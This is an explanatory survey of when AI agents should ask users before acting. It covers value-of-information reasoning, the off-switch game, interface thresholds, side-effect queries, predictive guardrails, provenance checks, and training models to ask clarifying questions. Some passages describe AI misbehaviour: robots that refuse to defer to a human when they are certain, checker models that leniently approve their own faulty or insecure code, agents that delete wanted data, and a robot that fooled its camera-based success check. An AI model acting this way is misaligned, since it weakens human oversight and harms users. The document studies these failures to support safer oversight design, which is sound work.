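A user can easily correct a wrong answer to a factual question because they can see it, but they may not notice that a lease has been deleted. Suppose they can restore the lease from the trash within thirty days, which would reduce the harm from 100 to 10, but there is only an even chance that they notice in time. The average harm is then 55, and the question is worth 2.75 instead of 5. If the user were certain to notice in time, the question would be worth only 0.5.

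The calculation is different when an agent repeatedly risks permanent damage. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) pointed out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees are built on the assumption that any mistake is recoverable, and essentially try everything. In their model, each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster in each round has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rounds.

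Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an algorithm must either consult a human mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough for an algorithm to learn under standard conditions, their algorithm needs help less and less often, and its performance approaches the mentor's. The basic method, described in the 2025 paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, is for the agent to act by itself in situations close to ones it has already asked about and to ask for help in unfamiliar ones. This can make the agent nearly as safe as its mentor, but the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is careless.

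### Users who make mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* also covers people who make mistakes. It assumes that they are "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to choose wrongly when the choice matters less:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is close to 0, the person almost always chooses correctly. If it is very large, they choose almost at random. The paper also assumes that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The incentive to wait is then

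$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting if it is very unsure and the person's answers reflect what is good for them. It loses more if it already has a strong reason to act or stop and the person often overrules it.

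Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". The car's goal is already clear, which is to drive safely to the school, and a toddler couldn't understand a fault in its driving or respond sensibly. If driving on is worth 100 more than stopping, and the toddler presses the button half the time at random, offering the choice loses 50 on average. They add that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, so the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

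The paper's formula probably overestimates how well users who approve things out of habit would catch harmful actions. With $\beta = 10$ in the inbox example, it predicts that the user would wrongly block more than a quarter of the good deletions but approve a disastrous one only about once in 22,000 times. Asking would then be worth 6.9, compared with 4.5 for acting at once. But a user who clicks "yes" without reading approves bad deletions, and does so just as often when the stakes are high. Wängberg and colleagues considered the paper's assumptions about beliefs and errors often unnatural, and their own formula can represent either kind of user.

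A system can misunderstand even a careful user's answer. Neth considers a noisy channel on which Rob might mishear Alice's "yes" as "no", or the reverse. When Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel, asking is ahead by only half a point, and that advantage would disappear if he misheard her just over 1.2% of the time. Neth also notes that Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reasonably avoid information because the information might mislead it.

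### Machines that have no doubt

*The Off-Switch Game* shows that if the robot is certain of $U$, the action's value to the person, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. A robot that is sure an action is worth 10 expects to gain nothing from asking, because the person can only approve the action or wrongly refuse it. Acting is better if there is any chance of a wrong refusal, and acting and waiting are equally good if the person is perfectly rational.

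In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved that if communication has a cost, however small, a robot with no doubt about the person's preferences never defers, even to someone completely rational. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while those that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

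The robot's certainty has this effect even when it is unjustified. If the email agent thinks the chance of harm is 0.1% when it is really 5%, it will value the question at 0.1 instead of 5 and probably won't ask. A robot that knows a person's preferences perfectly can also lack a relevant fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the person may know something about the world that makes the robot's plan disastrous.

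In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with no information about which action the person would like can't propose a good one for them to approve.

### Horvitz's thresholds

Designers of user interfaces had worked out a similar rule by 1999. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to open their calendar or make an appointment. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for them to check.

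Horvitz gave each result a value between 0 and 1, depending on what the system did and whether the user wanted its help. The values below are invented for illustration:

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the probability that the user wants help is $p$, acting is worth $p$ on average, asking is worth $0.8 + 0.1p$, and doing nothing is worth $1 - 0.6p$. The system should do nothing if $p$ is below about 29%, ask if it is between about 29% and 89%, and act if it is higher. If the system couldn't ask, it should act when $p$ is above 62.5% and do nothing when it is below.

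The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is busy and this lowers the value of asking by another 0.2, the system should ask only when $p$ is between 57% and 67%. If it lowers the value by another 0.3, the system should never ask. Horvitz observed that an unwanted action does more damage when the user is focused on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. If the user is in a hurry and wants help, doing nothing becomes worse, which lowers the threshold.

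LookOut had other ways to limit the harm from a bad guess. It waited before offering help, and waited longer for longer messages, because users wanted time to read. If the user didn't answer its question, it apologised and disappeared. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user do the rest. Similarly, an email agent could archive the messages it is unsure about instead of deleting them.

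An unneeded calendar window is a small nuisance, so thresholds chosen for it shouldn't be used for deletion. If the value of an unwanted action in the table falls from 0 to −10, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 89% to about 99%. In addition, LookOut estimated only the probability that the user wanted the service. The user who typed "clean up my inbox" certainly wants the service, so a system that checked only this would delete the lease without asking.

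### Estimating the value in practice

Current methods use a language model to estimate a question's value. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts the possible answers to several questions, and works out how each answer would change its decision. The agent then asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, or acts if no question's value exceeds its cost.

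A common rule is to let a model ask questions until it reaches a set level of confidence, such as 90%. A value-based method instead stops when another question is worth no more than it costs. One paper compared the two in guessing games where each question cost 0.05. A correct answer was worth 1 when the model was identifying an animal and 10 when it was diagnosing a patient. In one animal game, the value-based method stopped after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident but had already guessed the right answer, an alpaca. The 90% rule would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In one patient game, the 90% rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-based method went on to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

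Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking was very high. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, whereas never asking would have scored 0. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnoses than for animals, which is worrying because the diagnoses were the high-stakes case.

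Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that a method of this kind could also reduce the number of questions. In a simulated kitchen, their assistant asked about one eleventh as many questions as one that always asked, and satisfied almost as many of the user's hidden preferences. More time to think doesn't seem to be enough to make language models do this calculation. On the ambiguous factual questions, ordinary reasoning agents generally asked less as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing a better answer.

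These methods estimate the value of a question from the model's own beliefs, which may be wrong. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this in a test setting by using planning problems for which a solver can calculate how much worse the outcome could be if a fact is missing. The burden on the user is harder to measure. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and describe a realistic model of mental effort as an open research problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set a budget of words per message and penalize only messages that exceed it. Neither approach accounts for how one question might make the user less careful with the next. If the 124 identical prompts in the inbox example teach someone to click "yes", that person is less likely to catch the one that contains the lease, and this harm should be counted against the early prompts.

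## How can a system find the consequences it should ask about?

A system has to find a consequence before it can decide whether it is worth asking about. The email agent could estimate the value of asking about the lease only because its search had already found the lease. Researchers have developed several ways to check a plan before it runs, and the most exact comes from work on simulated robots.

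### Choosing which side effects to ask about

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that knows exactly what its actions will change but not which changes its user minds. The robot describes the world as a list of features, such as the cleanliness of a carpet or the position of a box. It knows that it may change some features and must not change others, and it leaves any feature it is unsure about unchanged until the user gives permission. So a badly chosen question can waste the user's time, but it can't cause an unwanted side effect as long as the list of features is complete.

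Suppose a user asks the robot to turn off a switch on the other side of an office. The robot can take four routes, with values invented for illustration:

| Route | What it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Through the door, moving a box | Door and box | 8 |
| Through the door, going around the box | Door | 5 |
| The long way round | Nothing | 2 |

The robot first works out which features could matter. It plans as if it were allowed to change everything, and the best route crosses the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, and the new best route involves the door and the box. It keeps ruling out combinations of features until no new ones appear. It doesn't ask about a vase in the next room, because none of these routes would touch it.

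Now suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about two features. Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret, which Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define in three steps. The regret of a plan is how much worse it is than the best plan, given what the user wants. Its maximum regret is the largest regret it could have under any preferences the user might hold. The minimax-regret plan is the one with the smallest maximum regret:

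$$R(f,r) = \max_g\,(r\cdot g) - r\cdot f, \qquad MR(f) = \max_{r} R(f,r), \qquad MMR = \min_f MR(f)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are plans, $r$ is one possible set of preferences, and $r\cdot f$ is the value of plan $f$ under those preferences. A plan has regret only if another plan would have done better. Planning by regret therefore differs from planning for the worst case, which is what the robot in inverse reward design did when it drove around the lava.

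Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to questions. If the robot asks about the features in $q$, and the user would in fact let it change the features in $C$, then $u(q,C)$ is the value of the best route it may take after hearing the answer. The maximum regret of the question is

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,C}\,\left[u(q',C) - u(q,C)\right]$$

where $q'$ is any other question about the same number of features. In the office example, this gives:

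| Question about | Worst case | Value after the best other question | Value after this question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User forbids only the carpet | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | User forbids only the carpet | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Door and box | User allows only the carpet | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door rather than the carpet and the box, because permission to move the box is useless if the robot can't open the door.

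Unlike the value of information, this calculation doesn't require probabilities, but it therefore ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user would accept a dirty carpet, a 90% chance that they would let the robot open the door, and a 90% chance that they would let it move the box. Asking about the door and the box would then be worth 7.1 on average, compared with 4.8 for asking about the carpet and the door.

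Regan and Boutilier's experiments suggest that a system can make good decisions without learning most of what the user wants. Their system asked whether an action in a given situation was worth at least a certain amount. It focused on situations that mattered to its current plan or to the plan that would outperform the current one in the worst case. In simulated problems with 50 unknown values, it found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, with about 68% of its original uncertainty remaining. Always asking about the most uncertain value reduced the remaining uncertainty to about 16%, but it was slower to reduce regret, which is how far the chosen plan could fall short of the best one.

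A robot may also not know of any safe route. It then needs to find one or establish that none exists, a problem Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) studied in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. In one of their examples, both possible routes change feature A, and each also changes one other feature. The user has a 50% chance of allowing the change to A and a 60% chance of allowing each of the others. If the robot starts by asking about one of the changes the user is more likely to allow, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with A, it needs 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes at once. The robot can then tell the user that it can't do the task safely.

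These methods need a complete model of what each action does and a ready-made list of features that the user also understands, and an agent working with someone's email has neither.

### Asking the model to criticise its plan

The simplest substitute is to have a language model review its own plan before acting. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model the rules of the task, the problem and the proposed plan. For each action, the model looks up the conditions that must hold, checks whether they do, and writes out the resulting state. It then concludes that the plan is correct, that it is wrong, or that it doesn't reach the goal.

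Writing out each state could reveal a side effect, but the verdict covers only whether the plan works. The plan to delete 6,200 messages would pass, because every message exists and the inbox ends up clean. A developer who wanted this method to produce an outcome question would have to add an instruction to look for changes the user didn't request and might not expect.

Rereading the plan also gives the model no new information about the world. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), self-monitoring did not reduce failures, and none of the designs led agents to check the state of the world before acting. Adding a critic didn't correct the agents' overconfidence, because the critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't check the state itself. The paper recommends having a reliable validator intercept impossible actions instead of letting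 the model decide whether to check. Such a validator would still allow a deletion that is possible but unwanted.

### Simulating the results

Some systems predict what an action will lead to. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a "world model", which predicts how the environment will change. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a Python project changes the computer's main installation of Python to make the code run. This seemingly harmless fix can break other software that depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the whole system.

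The world model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a list of safety policies. It predicts the next screen and describes longer-term effects in words, such as whether the action would create an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts these into a risk score. If every candidate action scores above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and tries again.

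SafePred scored over 97.6% for safety on two benchmarks, but its warnings go to the agent, not the user. A developer could have the agent ask the user when it runs out of acceptable actions. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) similarly discards every action with an unsafe predicted result and defers if none remain. In both cases, whether the agent stops depends on what counts as unsafe. A policy against deleting contracts might prevent the lease from being deleted, but a policy that covers only passwords and payments wouldn't.

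A November 2026 test casts doubt on how much prediction helps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could request a prediction, and agents whose actions the predictor could block. The table shows the results on digital tasks. Each cell gives a safety score out of 100, for staying within limits on tools, data and information sharing, followed by a task completion score.

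| Model | No prediction | Optional prediction | Predictor can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking raised all four safety scores, but three of the models completed less of their work, and the agents processed about 6.3 times as much text. In simulated household tasks, blocking increased the share of runs that succeeded and were confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but reduced it for the other three models.

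Optional predictions made little difference, partly because the agents often didn't request them. GPT-5.6 Terra used the predictor in a quarter of the digital tasks and none of the household ones. In the digital tasks, agents changed their next action after about 90% of predictions, but their rate of correcting unsafe actions never exceeded 20%. A prediction could also give false reassurance. In one publishing task, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published without further checks.

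The predictors were also worse at detecting risky actions beyond the immediate step. Several detected a much smaller share of them, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can hide this failure because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns is 95% accurate.

An agent that can't simulate every step has to choose which ones to check. *CASEL* (2026) compared ways of choosing in a simulation. Focusing the checks on steps with serious and hard-to-reverse consequences led to roughly half as many severe side effects as focusing them on the steps the agent was least sure about. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each check would work, so the benefit in real use could be quite different. But the result agrees with the value-of-information calculation, in which an agent that is 99% sure may still have good reason to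 ask.

### Dry runs

A dry run tests a plan without making real changes. The software either carries out the plan on a copy of the data or lists what it would change. The email agent did a simple dry run when it searched for the messages its rule would delete, which let it give an exact number of receipts.

*DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving agents in a simulated city, includes a method called SimAct, in which the agent proposes up to four plans for the day. The simulator copies the current state, leaving out anything the agent couldn't know, and runs each plan to the end of the day. It reports how late the agent would be and how much it would spend, and recommends the cheapest plan that gets everything done. The agent must run the simulation before it starts and again after any deviation. SimAct was designed this way because agents misjudged what their plans would do, but rarely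 failed for lack of information.

A dry run produces a list of changes, so a developer still needs a rule for turning that list into a question. Showing the user all 6,200 messages would be no better than showing them 124 permission prompts. A rule such as "ask before permanently deleting any attachment" would pick out the lease, but also several hundred advertising brochures.

A dry run also shows only effects that occur within the copy before the trial ends. If deleted messages first go to the trash, the trial may end while the lease is still recoverable, even though the mail service will permanently delete it thirty days later. Testing on a copy of a mailbox can't show how someone will react to an email.

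Zhao and colleagues tested this approach by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and giving the agent the actual result. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 when a model predicted the result. The completion score was also about four points lower. The agent received an accurate result for each action tested but still broke rules later in the task.

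### Tracing an action back to the request

Provenance analysis traces an action back to what justifies it in the user's request or in information the agent has since gathered, whereas simulation works forwards from the action to its results. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a system that does this tracing before any action that would change something. It uses the request, the documentation for the agent's tools, the record of earlier actions and results, and the part of the plan that the action is meant to carry out.

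A language model first checks whether the tool suits the task. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money fails this check. The model then checks where each detail came from, so an amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. Details that the agent is supposed to write itself, such as the text of an email, are exempt. Finally, the model checks whether the request could equally justify a different action. An instruction to "handle" a payment request could mean paying it or declining it. The model doesn't see the proposed action during this check, so it can't justify the agent's choice after the fact. If any check fails, the system blocks the action, and the agent can ask the user what they meant.

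She and colleagues compared this with a single prompt that asked a model directly whether the action matched the user's intent. They used recorded runs from two benchmarks and averaged the results over 11 models:

| | Direct prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Good runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
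| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The 2.1% miss rate is impressive, but nearly all the requests behind those runs were underspecified, and the last check looks for exactly that. WorkBench has a wider mix of errors, and its results depended much more on the model. GPT-5 missed more bad runs with ProvenanceGuard (7.4%) than with the direct prompt (2.3%), though it also stopped far fewer successful runs. The increase in false alarms on Agent-SafetyBench wasn't statistically significant, but with only 34 good runs the test could easily have missed a real difference.

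Even a fairly low false-alarm rate leads to many unnecessary questions if bad actions are rare. If 100 of 10,000 tasks included a bad action, ProvenanceGuard would stop 81 of them at the WorkBench rates, but it would also stop 1,287 tasks that were going to succeed. Some of those interruptions might be reasonable, since an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what an unclear request meant.

Provenance analysis mostly produces clarifying questions. It would probably flag that "clean up my inbox" could mean archiving or deleting. If the user then answered "delete them, anything over a year old", deleting the lease would pass every check, because the tool, the date and the interpretation would all come from the user's own words. The method also relies on the agent's plan, and She and colleagues acknowledge that a plan based on a misreading of the request can justify a wrong action.

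### What the checks leave out

A system can find only the consequences that its model of the situation represents. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* described an example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put one there. The robot instead held the block where it appeared in the camera images to be in the slot, though it was far away. The team apparently fixed this by adding information about the position of the robot's joints. Examining the same images more carefully might not have helped.

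An agent can also carry out a mistaken plan perfectly. *CURA* (2026), which describes an alarm for agents that operate computers, includes a document-editing task in which the agent followed its plan exactly but deleted things it should have kept, because the plan rested on assumptions about style. An alarm that watches for trouble during execution has nothing to detect here. The paper suggests reading the plan and separating the edits supported by evidence from those based only on the agent's beliefs. An agent could then ask about the unsupported edits.

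A system could also look for large or unusual changes, without trying to list every possible harm. Arbital suggests that a system could check all big impacts with the user and flag steps unlike anything in previously approved plans. Like Herd's threshold, this would probably catch the deletion of 6,200 messages but not single out the lease.

### Using a separate model

A model tends to be too generous when it checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same actions in different settings. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, the probability that a randomly chosen piece of working code got a higher rating than a faulty one was 0.99. This fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code.

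More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect, so the problem seems to arise when the action appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can avoid this fairly easily by moving the action into a new conversation. Another solution is to use a different model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's code even when the conversation made the code look like its own.

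A different model may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge made many of the same errors as language models, including the more powerful versions.

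Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second check. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their errors were independent, only 4% would get past both. If the second checker misses half of what the first one misses, 10% get past both.

A separate model may also be worse at predicting consequences. Zhao and colleagues found that blocking raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own predictions, but by only 2.7 points when Gemini 3.7 Flash made them and 3.7 points when DeepSeek V4 Flash did.

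A checker's access to information may matter more than which model it uses. If an agent misses a lease because it is a scanned image attached to an email with no subject line, a second model that receives only the agent's search results will miss it too. Another copy of the agent's own model might find the lease if the harness lets it open the attachments.

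## How are language models taught to ask?

A language model may know what to ask and still not ask, because most of its training rewards answering. Developers usually refine a model by having raters, either people or another model, compare its replies, and then training it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Raters often prefer a finished piece of work to a question. They see how the reply reads, but seldom see what happens weeks later if it was based on a wrong assumption.

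Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and a correct answer scores 1. A model that guesses scores 0.5 on average. If the rater scores only the first reply, asking a question scores 0 because it isn't an answer. If the rater scores the final answer, after the user has replied, asking scores close to 1. The first method would therefore train the model to guess, and the second would train it to ask.

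Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that ratings tend to reward questions for fluent wording rather than for how much they reveal. A model trained on such ratings asks safe, generic questions, if it asks any.

Giving a model examples to imitate may not be enough to teach it to ask, either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained two small models on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. The models' answers improved, but neither asked any questions in the main test.

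### Setting a threshold for asking

KnowNo (2023), an early method from researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind, uses data to decide when a language model should ask, without retraining the model. It was designed for robots that follow spoken or written requests. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal, the model lists the possible next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo then needs a cut-off for deciding which actions are plausible.

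The cut-off comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. People first mark the correct action in a set of practice scenarios. For each scenario, the method calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct action, so a high score means the model did badly. With $n$ scenarios and a tolerated error rate of $\varepsilon$, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. With 99 scenarios and a tolerated error rate of 10%, that is the 90th score.

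If the 90th score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. When it gives the plastic bowl 0.8 and the metal bowl 0.1, only one action remains and the robot takes it. When it gives them 0.55 and 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which bowl the user meant.

At least 90% of the time, the correct action will then be among those the robot keeps, as long as new scenarios come from the same source as the practice ones. This holds even if the model's probabilities are unreliable, because a worse model gets a looser cut-off and has to ask more often. But the 90% is an average across all scenarios, so the failures could include every case involving a metal bowl.

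Liang, Zhang and Fisac extended the method in 2024 with "introspective planning", in which the model consults stored examples of reasoning about similar requests. This allowed tighter cut-offs and fewer unnecessary questions. Many commercial AI services don't give developers the probabilities that these methods require, so *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model write down its uncertainty as part of its reply.

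Matsnev has the agent rate how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1, before each action, and then separately rate its confidence in the action. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask. A confidence rating alone would be ambiguous. An agent told to "find me a shirt" might report low confidence because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, in which case it should search carefully, or because the user didn't give a size, in which case it should ask.

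The tests used simulated shopping and household tasks, and half of the requests had a detail removed, such as the colour of a product or the object to be moved. On the household tasks, the two-number method scored 73% higher than a single confidence score, averaged over five models, on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household requests, and 94% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. On the shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, and nearly three quarters of the requests it asked about were complete.

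Writing these assessments also seemed to take effort away from the task. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the two-number method, and some drops were much larger. DeepSeek-v3.2 recognised slightly more of the incomplete household requests (93% instead of 90%), but its success rate fell from 54% to 23%. Matsnev found that agents often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action.

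The cut-off of 0.5 was also chosen by hand, whereas KnowNo derives its cut-off from data. Raising the 0.5 cut-off to 0.75 reduced the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. The number a model writes down may rank its doubts usefully without being a reliable probability. All five models were overconfident about their actions.

### Rewarding questions that get useful replies

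Another approach is to change what training rewards. Li and colleagues developed CIGAsk, which rewards a model both for deciding correctly whether to ask and for asking questions whose answers help. In one of their examples, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019.

At each step the model can think, ask a question or give its final answer. If it asks a question, GPT-4o replies as the user. GPT-4o is given the year the user means, but is told to answer only what the model asked and to push back on vague questions. The model makes five attempts at each problem, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely.

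To score a question, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. It measures how likely the frozen copy is to produce the correct answer $y^*$ after reading the conversation $h$, with and without the user's reply $u$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid h \text{ with } u) - \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid h \text{ without } u)$$

The model's question stays in both versions, so it earns credit only for what the reply adds. CIGAsk limits the result to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. The following numbers are invented for illustration, and assume that the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 20% without the reply:

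| Model's question | Probability with the reply | IG | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which period are you asking about?" | 80% | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| "Could you provide more context?" | 21% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A question that gets a misleading reply | 10% | −0.69, raised to −0.5 | −0.15 |

In one example, an untrained model asked for more context. The user only repeated that they were asking about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave a wrong figure, 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant. The user said 2019, and the model gave the correct figure, 73,260.

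This reward can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no reply to score. CIGAsk therefore adds a reward for the decision itself, using labels that show whether each problem is ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous problem | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear problem | −0.3 | 0 |

The final answer also earns up to 1 for accuracy. In the illustration, asking about the period and then answering correctly earns 1 + 0.3 + 0.42 = 1.72, while guessing wrongly earns −0.3. A model that asks for more context and then guesses wrongly still earns 0.31, so the reward for the decision encourages asking but does little to improve the question. (The training rescales these rewards before using them, so the totals show only the direction in which each one pushes.)

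The reward for the decision also favours asking. If the model estimates a probability $p$ that a problem is ambiguous, asking has an expected reward of $0.6p - 0.3$ and answering has one of $-0.3p$. Before any rescaling, asking therefore has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above one third. That threshold would rise to one half if a direct answer to a clear problem earned +0.3 instead of 0.

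Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial documents. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct one.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
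| Prompted to choose for itself | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained only on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for the decision | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

When the researchers only prompted the model to choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear problems than ambiguous ones. Without the reward for the decision, the model rarely asked, and it asked badly when it did. It sometimes answered its own question without waiting for the user.

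The frozen copy mattered a great deal. When the model in training scored its own questions, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous problems and its answer score fell to 0.607. Li and colleagues think this happened because the scoring standard shifted as the model changed.

The quality of the simulated user mattered too. Replacing GPT-4o with a much weaker model reduced the share of ambiguous problems the trained model asked about from 87% to 46%. In a check of eight conversations, the weaker model gave a reply consistent with what the user wanted in only one. A model can evidently learn not to ask if the simulated users it trains with give confused answers, as real users sometimes do.

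### Training a separate questioner

Deng and colleagues use a similar reward for agents that take actions. They train a small model, the "clarifier", to watch another model work through customer-service tasks for a shop or an airline. After each action, the clarifier sees the result and decides whether to ask the user a question.

Its reward measures how much the exchange helps it predict the user's goal, $G$, instead of a final answer:

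$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation and record of actions so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the user's reply. Dividing by $L$, the length of the written goal, prevents long goals from counting for more. Staying silent earns 0, and an irrelevant question can earn less because the extra text makes the goal harder to predict. Unlike in CIGAsk, the model being trained does the scoring, and Deng and colleagues report steady improvement with no sign of collapse. The models in the two papers were trained on different tasks, so it isn't clear how generally a frozen copy is necessary.

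Five agents averaged a success rate of 23.6% with no clarifier, 23.0% with a larger but untrained one, and 27.3% with the trained one. The trained clarifier was trained only on shop tasks but helped more on airline tasks. When the researchers replaced its reward with another model's rating of each question, success on the airline tasks fell to 8%, below the same agent's 14.3% with no clarifier. This supports their criticism of ordinary ratings, since questions that were rated well made the agent worse.

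The gains from asking were small partly because missing information wasn't the agents' main problem. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier, 17.8% with the trained one, and only 18% when it had the user's full goal from the start.

The clarifier asks after the agent has acted and seen the result, which is a more serious limitation for preventing harm. This timing works well when a search fails because the order number is missing, but a question asked after a permanent deletion would come too late to prevent it.

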